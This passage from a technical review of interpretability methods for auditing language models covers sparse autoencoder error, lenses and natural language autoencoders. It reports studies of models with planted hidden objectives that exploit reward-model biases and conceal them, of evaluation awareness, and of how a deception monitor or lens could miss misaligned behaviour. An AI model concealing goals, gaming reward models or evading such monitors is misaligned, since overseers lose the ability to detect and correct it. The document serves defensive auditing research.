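The map predicted about half of the error vector, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear readout accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length, and for more than 90% in the main result. Larger SAEs made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

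Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active latents held fixed, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error, measured as a share of the activations' variance. Extrapolating these trends divides the error into three parts: absent features, which are the linear error that wider dictionaries would eventually remove; linear error that would remain at any width; and nonlinear error, which would also remain. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, so it may not stay constant in every layer.

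Features are also harder to find in the nonlinear error than in the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on each part. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, while the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

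Yet the model uses both parts of the error. When the researchers replaced an activation with its reconstruction, the model predicted text less well. Adding back either part restored some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size. An auditor can still detect a feature in the linear error by training a linear probe on the whole activation, but may miss it with a probe that receives only the SAE's latents.

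### The error that remains in very wide dictionaries

OpenAI researchers had already found signs of an error that doesn't disappear with width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the mean squared error L of a dictionary with n latents, k of them active at once:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

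The formula's first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on dictionary size, so it sets a floor on the error. With 64 active latents, that floor is 0.19, and the formula gives an error of 0.31 for a million latents and 0.22 for a billion. About 60% of the million-latent dictionary's error would therefore remain even if the dictionary were infinitely large.

Doubling the number of active latents, k, lowers the floor by only about 6%. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, d, because an SAE with d active latents can reconstruct any activation without having found any features.

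Gao and colleagues speculated that activations contain a dense component, such as random noise, that a short list of active latents can't capture. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao's team fitted the formula at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model, and links differences between layers to curved structure in the activations. If that is right, at least some of the floor comes from curved features.

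Later SAEs still have substantial reconstruction error. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports 85% for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 160 active latents. The models and layers differ, so the two figures don't measure progress.

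Even an SAE that explained 99.99% of the variance could miss a rare feature completely. In the earlier example, a feature active once in 10,000 samples added only 0.01 to the variance, or about one part in 400,000 of the total across 4,096 dimensions.

### Concepts without a latent

One way to find what a dictionary lacks is to check it for concepts the model is known to have learned. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a prompt that named a concept, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude write a description of each. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept.

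Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but the researchers found latents in it for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders had latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In every category, concepts that appeared often in text nearly always had a latent, while rare ones usually didn't. For each autoencoder, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

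| Latents in the dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Live latents | Concept frequency needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah uses San Francisco to suggest that a very large number of features may be this rare. Anthropic's dictionary had latents for some of the city's neighborhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary,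 which would be more than a billion. Olah calls these features a kind of dark matter and thinks it may be impossible to find features below some frequency without a much more efficient method.

A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The dictionary therefore covers more information than the borough test suggests, but an auditor who reads descriptions one at a time could still miss a dangerous capability, because two latents with harmless descriptions could specify it jointly.

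Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to compare the dictionary with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Some features were active on 6% of samples and others on only about three in a million. The researchers gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, which keeps exactly the k strongest latents for each input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

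The test is harder than a typical layer in that its active features are more crowded. By the √(k/d) rule, 20 active features in 100 dimensions disturb a linear reading by about 0.45, compared with 0.11 for 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions. But crowding doesn't fully explain the poor recovery, because the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally frequent. The other three SAE types still recovered almost none in that easier test, despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

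The sparsity penalty can also favor a new latent for a common combination over one for a rare feature. Suppose "French" and "recipe" have perpendicular directions, and both are active at strength 1. Representing them with two latents adds 2 to the penalty, while a single "French recipe" latent pointing along the diagonal adds only √2, or about 1.4. If French recipes appear on one token in 100 and a concealed feature on one in a million, a latent for the combination lowers the loss 10,000 times as often as a latent for the concealed feature. An SAE with room for one more latent will therefore usually learn the combination, even if it already has latents for "French" and "recipe".

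### Latents that split, or fail to respond

A broad latent in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents for concepts missing from the smaller ones, such as a group related to earthquakes.

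Splitting makes an audit longer and its descriptions less useful. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examines 722 hand-labelled latents and finds that 82% share their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 latents. Much of this overlap isn't splitting, because the collection spans two models and many layers, and one would expect those to have separate latents for the same property. But ten latents labelled "she" come from a single layer and component. An auditor given a label must choose, on average, among about seven equally likely latents.

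Absorption is harder to notice because it leaves gaps in a latent that seems to have a clear meaning. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. Activating both on algebra would increase the sparsity penalty. If the algebra latent's direction includes the mathematics component, the SAE can leave the mathematics latent inactive and still reconstruct the activation. The mathematics latent then responds to most mathematics but not to algebra. Similarly, a monitor that tracks a latent labelled "deception" could miss one kind of deception if a narrower latent with a different label has absorbed it.

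Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, meaning that a latent often fails to activate on the kind of text it supposedly detects. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected examples that activated a latent, had a language model write similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. In one of the million-latent SAEs, 82 of 1,347 latents with highly accurate descriptions activated on no more than half of the new texts.

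People who compared the generated texts with the original examples confirmed that the misses were real. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. But the test excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries because they were too rare or didn't activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The results therefore provide little evidence about the rare latents that an auditor may care about most.

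A latent can pass this test and still be a poor detector of the concept in its label, because the generated texts resemble the examples it already responds to. To test labels directly, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short passages for discussions of brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions, then checked latents with those labels from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The latents were inactive on most of the relevant passages. For example, the one for tourist attractions didn't respond to a passage about Angkor Wat. Other latents often responded to the passages these latents missed, and one for the history of tourist attractions responded to every highly relevant passage. An auditor who wants to monitor a concept therefore needs to find a group of latents and test the group on independent examples.

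Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, identified another cause of missed detections in TopK SAEs. These SAEs keep only the k latents with the highest readings, so a slight change in wording can push a latent below the cutoff even if its reading hardly changes. The researchers trained SAEs on GPT-2 and measured latents' sensitivity, meaning how reliably they stayed active when a passage was paraphrased. For rarer latents, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, although reconstruction improved. At larger k, the weakest active latents had readings closer to those of the latents just below the cutoff. Latents nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%.

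The two sets of results partly disagree. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with a wider dictionary and rose when more latents were active, whereas Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect and that sensitivity fell when more latents were active. They used different tests and mostly different types of SAE, and they looked separately at rarer latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens. Even these latents are thousands of times more common than a concept at the threshold for the Claude dictionaries. Adding a training term that keeps a latent ranked above its competitors in paraphrases recovered about 9 percentage points of sensitivity.

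A latent can have the correct direction and still never respond to its feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a small artificial network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions, and matched each feature to the nearest SAE latent. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained one. The failures in the well-trained SAE came from features that point in opposite directions. Matching by absolute cosine similarity pairs both features with the same latent, but the ReLU sets that latent's activation to zero for one of them.

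Adding or subtracting that latent's direction can still control the feature it fails to detect. Successfully changing a model's behaviour by altering a latent (steering) therefore doesn't prove that the latent works as a monitor. Bal repeated the matching test on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only seven of 83 concepts had a close match, and one of those seven latents never responded. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate for larger models.

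### Disagreement between dictionaries

Training the same kind of SAE twice on the same data, with different random starting weights, can produce different dictionaries. *Descriptive Collision* takes earlier findings of this kind as a sign that an SAE's latents aren't fixed parts of the model. These differences can help an auditor who trains several dictionaries, but they make finding no trace of a capability in a single dictionary weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

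Korznikov and colleagues tested how much SAEs depend on the directions they learn. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B. The first restricted version kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second kept its encoder at random values. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move only if its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

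| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latents' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that a dictionary can score well even if each latent stays fairly close to a random direction. They also show that many different dictionaries score almost equally well, which helps explain why separate training runs disagree. An auditor can't use high scores on these tests as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

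But the soft-frozen directions are much less random than they sound. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Each latent could therefore align substantially with a real feature, and its encoder could learn freely. The fully frozen versions did worse on several tests. They explained 58% to 60% of the variance, and with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

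In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input text, so the latents can reflect patterns in that text. A clear description of a latent therefore doesn't show that the model computes or uses the feature described.

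Researchers who work on SAEs accepted the result but disputed how much it meant. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the automated method for describing latents partly explained the similarity. Chanin's later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports the broader concern about the tests. It found two of the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, too unreliable to use, and the others noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. If a test can barely distinguish a good SAE from a bad one, similar scores don't show that two SAEs are equally good. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

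An auditor can learn more from tests that change the model's activations than from descriptions alone. Templeton and colleagues raised the strength of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction affects behaviour in the expected way, but it doesn't rule out other directions with the same effect.

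### Features that don't lie along one line

Each latent in an SAE is a single direction, but some features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues cite work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. A circle suits quantities that repeat, such as the day of the week, because Sunday can lie next to Monday. Anthropic suggests that it makes sense to treat the whole circle as one feature instead of seven if the model also places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

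A circular feature can still be linear in the sense that matters most for an auditor. Anthropic distinguishes having a single direction from behaving linearly, which means that features combine by addition and become more intense as their vectors get longer. Circular features can add together and intensify this way, and a linear probe can then detect any one point on the circle, though it also responds to neighbouring points.

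An SAE has to approximate the circle with separate latents. If seven are evenly spaced around it and only one can be active at a time, the SAE leaves about 6% of the squared length unexplained, averaged over the circle. With fourteen latents, it leaves less than 2%. Three latents can reconstruct every point exactly if two may be active together, but this increases the sparsity penalty. The SAE may therefore learn many latents for neighbouring arcs, each with a sensible description. An auditor who reads them one by one won't see that they form a circle.

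This approximation would also contribute to the nonlinear part of the error. With seven latents, a linear map could predict only about 6% of the error from the activation, because the error changes direction each time the point passes from one latent's arc to the next. If the SAE left out the circle entirely, the error would be linear, because a linear map could recover the whole plane that contains the circle.

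Circles alone can't explain a nonlinear error that stays constant as dictionaries grow, because doubling the number of latents on a circle cuts its error to about a quarter. Curved families with more independent properties need far more latents. If each property needs 20 steps, a family with three properties needs 8,000 latents and one with six needs 64 million. Such families could leave an error that barely falls across the dictionary sizes researchers have tested, though these calculations aren't evidence that language models contain them.

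A feature that stores different values at different magnitudes causes another problem. Engels and colleagues cite "onion-like" representations in small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. Suppose a network stores a list of colors by writing the first at full strength, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. If red and blue have perpendicular directions, "red, blue, red" becomes 1.01 units of red and 0.1 units of blue.

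An SAE with latents for red and blue could rebuild this activation well, but an auditor who looks only at which latents are active would miss the order of the list. The auditor would also need a very accurate reading to recover the third color. Leaving that color out changes the activation by 0.01 units, which adds a squared error of about one ten-thousandth of the activation's squared length, so the SAE's training loss barely penalizes the omission. To use such a code, the model would also need to read very small differences, and interference would make that difficult in a crowded layer. The experiments on recurrent networks don't establish that large transformers store information this way.

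### Treating the unexplained part as a signal

An auditor can search the error for what makes a model unusual instead of discarding it. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one dictionary, which they call an atlas, on several models at once and use it as a reference for a new model. Each atlas has 65,536 latents and covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

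To audit a new model, they run the same text through it and through the four reference models. The atlas converts the reference models' activations into latent strengths z. A linear map D then predicts the new model's activation h from z, and the difference

r = h − Dz

is the residual. Since z comes only from the reference models, activity that is peculiar to the new model tends to end up in r. Wu and Che train a separate SAE on this residual and examine its latents.

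The researchers tested the method by adding hidden objectives to Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with small sets of extra trained weights. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and to promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual latents by how much more active they were on text that showed the objective than on control text. The top latent matched the planted objective in every run. Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions reduced the rate of the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, and the rate on control prompts stayed at zero.

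On Mistral, an ordinary SAE ranked its best latent for the objective twelfth, and a dictionary trained on a pair of models ranked its best ninth. The atlas therefore shortened the search, but an auditor who read the top twelve latents from any of these tools would have found the objective. All three tools also used text in which the model was already showing the behaviour.

The residual also revealed a difference that nobody had planted. An atlas built without Qwen left 73% of Qwen's variance unexplained, compared with 53% when Qwen was one of the reference models. One group of residual latents was related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest and putting public order before individual rights. Qwen initially refused to engage with every prompt in one political set and used a law-and-order framing for every prompt in another. Suppressing the group's direction reduced these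 rates to 64% and 42%, with almost no effect on 100 prompts about subjects such as mathematics and recipes. Wu and Che caution that Qwen is unusual here only relative to the other four models, and that the group might disappear from the residual if the atlas included models trained more like Qwen.

The atlases leave 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even for the models they were trained on, so a large residual isn't itself a warning sign. The residual contains both activity peculiar to the new model and ordinary activity the atlas failed to learn. If all the reference models acquired the same hidden behaviour, perhaps from the same web text, the atlas could learn it as ordinary activity, and it would then be missing from the residual.

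## Do tools that translate activations into words see more?

A sparse autoencoder gives an auditor a list of directions, but someone still has to work out what each one means. In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that produce words directly. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description of the activation. Both have exposed things that models left out of their answers, and the descriptions helped some auditing agents find a hidden goal that agents with sparse autoencoders almost always missed. But both tools favor content that a model can put into words, and a model can do many tasks without using such content.

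### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens applies the output layer's matrix W directly to earlier activations. It often gives nonsense in the earlier layers, where the model may represent a concept along a different direction from the one the output layer reads. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by calculating how a tiny change in each entry of an activation would change each entry of the final layer's activation, at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a d-by-d table called a Jacobian.

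A Jacobian from a single text reflects the model's general tendencies, but also whatever that text happens to call for. To isolate the general tendencies, the researchers average over token positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the activation at the chosen layer and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The lens then uses J in place of all the layers in between:

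lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The norm step rescales the activation, as the model does before its output layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The auditor then reads the highest-scoring tokens. Each token has a J-lens vector, a row of the table WJ, which is the direction in which that token's score rises fastest.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so its later layers use what the lens reads. An older method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map that predicts the model's output. On prompts like this one, it tends to list the final answer at every layer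 and miss the intermediate step.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has entries, and the J-lens vectors together can span the whole space. The J-space is the set of points reachable by adding up at most k of these vectors, with no negative weights, so it is not a subspace (a flat region such as a plane through the origin). Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less.

The three spokes from the earlier example span the plane, but with k = 1 the J-space consists of only three rays. An activation of length 1 that lies halfway between two rays is 60 degrees from each, so its nearest point in the J-space is half a unit along either ray. That point accounts for a quarter of the activation's squared length, and the remainder accounts for three quarters. With k = 2, the J-space would fill the plane and leave no remainder. Because the remainder depends on k and on the activation,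 an auditor can't search "outside the J-space" by looking along a fixed set of other directions.

### A small component with a large effect

In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are active on a typical token. Together they explain at most 10% of the activations' variance, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

The share is similarly small for single concepts. Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model with "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance.

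To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced one part of the chosen item's concept vector with the same part of another item's. Swapping the J-space component moved the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Even that 5% seems to have depended on the J-space, because the effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values, which kept later layers from writing the new item back into the J-space.

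The lens is built from effects on output tokens, so its vectors should be good at changing which word the model says. A second experiment is more informative because it tests reasoning. It used 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the spider question, and measured how often the answer changed to match a new middle step.

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
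|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming experiment, the researchers scaled the J-space component and the remainder to the same length. Before scaling, the J-space component has only 7% of the squared length, so the remainder is between three and four times longer. The equal-length comparison could therefore understate the remainder's normal effect. But in a related test, where the researchers injected a concept and asked the model to report it, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

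Variance explained measures how much of an activation's size a tool accounts for, not how much the model's behaviour changes when that part of the activation changes. In these results, the J-space accounts for little of the variance but has most of the effect on reporting and multi-step reasoning.

### What a model can do with the J-space suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the model still judged sentiment and grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. They removed only the strongest vectors, so these tasks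 may still use weaker ones.

A test with Spanish passages shows how the same information can serve both kinds of task. The researchers swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one while the model processed a question about the passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

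For some tasks, the lens shows almost nothing of what the model is tracking. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of equal width, it has to track how many characters each line contains. The lens showed almost no numbers during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

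The capabilities that could lie outside the J-space are therefore practised, automatic ones, where the model recognises a pattern and responds in a fixed way. The switch described earlier, which turns on an existing behaviour when two features are present, is more like the line-wrapping task than the spider question. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a misaligned behaviour could bypass the J-space if training has reinforced it into a fixed circuit. A plan the model has to work out for a new situation is more likely to pass through the J-space.

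This fits the earlier argument that training favors a shared direction for a concept that many circuits use, but not for a switch that only one component writes and only one reads. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons respond up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions.

Other tools can still detect information outside the J-space. The researchers trained a linear probe for past tense and removed its J-space component. On past-tense sentences, the probe's reading still rose by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. An auditor who suspected that tense mattered could have confirmed it with the probe, but wouldn't have got the idea from the lens.

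### Missing words and false alarms

The lens has vectors only for single-token concepts. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a concept without a short name may not appear in a recognisable form. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a "template lens", which averages the activations just before each of about 12,700 words. It handles longer words well, but somebody must choose the words beforehand, and it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

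This restriction also makes failed experiments hard to interpret. Swapping one country for another gave the expected new answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping small numbers at normal strength worked in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it along directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

Even a clear list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "User", "deceive" and "refuse" could come from a plan to deceive the user or a decision not to. Some lists make no sense to a reader, and in the first third of the layers nearly all of them are noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the lens fails to read those layers or whether the layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

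False alarms are a problem if an auditor wants to scan many conversations. The researchers used the words "fictional" and "simulation" to score evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They compared the scores with the output of a natural language autoencoder, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. A flagged position had a higher score than an unflagged one 85% of the time. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 77% of the flagged positions also catches 23% of the others. That would mean about 140 alarms at unflagged positions for every alarm at a flagged one. Some of the alarms at unflagged positions might be correct, since the autoencoder can also be wrong.

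It is also unclear how much the lens adds to reading the transcript. In an early outside test on Qwen2.5 7B, a detector based on the lens looked for cases where the model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a detector based on word counts, and the difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. One practical advantage of the lens is that, once J has been computed, reading an activation takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

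### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the limit of single words by training two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training reduces

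L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some autoencoders drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read many text fragments and guess what a model would be representing at the end of each. They first train both copies on these guesses, then add a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far.

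The share of variance explained is 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. It is 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so the descriptions still leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The method also scales every activation to length one, so the descriptions can't convey an activation's original size.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model later wrote. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model switched to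 the new rhyme about half the time, although some of the lines were odd.

### What the descriptions found in audits

Anthropic used these autoencoders while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the message contained any plausible hint of it, such as the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The Jacobian lens showed no Russian words at those early positions. The autoencoder's reading has some independent support, because the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

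In another case, a calculator tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE latents led to the same explanation.

The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognises tests more often than it says so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The percentages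 therefore depend on how many tokens were sampled, and are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating what the model believed.

This method can also miss a model's awareness of being tested, even when the model states it openly. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model's written reasoning did. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, but descriptions of tokens right next to it didn't mention a test either.

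Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden goal. The model exploits supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and hides this. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models score this higher. AI agents had to find the common cause of these habits. Without access to the training data, agents with the tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

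The autoencoder's training text contained nothing about these biases, but both of its parts began as copies of the audited model. They therefore already had the hidden knowledge, and training seems to have brought it out. The output also depended on the layer. An autoencoder reading a layer just before the model's midpoint produced mentions of reward models, while one reading a layer two thirds of the way through produced mentions of particular biases but not the general idea. An auditor who had read only the later layer would probably have missed the root cause.

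### What a description can invent or omit

The descriptions contain many false statements. Those for the couplet mentioned lines of verse that weren't in the prompt, and a description of a text about Korean history named a source that the text didn't include. Statements about general themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's intentions this way. Because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, it may add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain.

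Descriptions can be false and still allow accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence against information being hidden in the exact wording. But a later experiment with Qwen2.5 7B began training with deliberately implausible descriptions, and the resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The reconstructor had evidently learned which false statements went with which activations.

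Omissions are harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as a backdoor's trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations. But a verbaliser isn't restricted to linear readouts, so it may find features that linear probes and SAEs miss. Each description takes hundreds of tokens, so auditors can't practically describe the activation at every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

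A reconstruction can also explain most of the variance and still omit something important. Suppose an activation contains three ordinary features with strengths 7, 5 and 5, and a switch with strength 1, all along perpendicular directions. Its squared length is 49 + 25 + 25 + 1 = 100. A description that conveys the ordinary features perfectly but omits the switch leaves a squared error of 1, so the reconstruction captures 99% of the squared length. If a later layer starts a dangerous behaviour whenever the switch's strength exceeds 0.5, the missing 1% determines whether the behaviour occurs, because the switch has strength 1 in the original activation and 0 in the reconstruction. A description that mentioned only the switch would predict the behaviour correctly while capturing 1% of the squared length.

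If the switch is rarely on, leaving it out of the description barely changes the average error over many activations, as with the rare features that SAEs miss. Training also does little to make the verbaliser mention the switch, because even when it is on, describing it lowers the error by at most 1, while describing a feature of strength 5 can lower it by 25.

An auditor can test importance more directly by replacing activations with their reconstructions and checking whether the model's behavior changes, as Engels and colleagues did with SAEs. In this example, the test would reveal the omission only on an input that turns the switch on.

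## Could an audit list the neurons and weights instead of the directions?

Sparse autoencoders, lenses and written descriptions all leave part of an activation unexplained, and nobody can try every direction in what remains. But a model has a fixed number of components that write to its activations, so an auditor could list them and examine each one.

### A finite list of writers

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list the vectors that make up the residual stream: the token's embedding, plus one vector per layer from the attention heads and one from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that contains the neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) breaks the MLP's vector down further:

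MLP output = H₁V₁ + H₂V₂ + …

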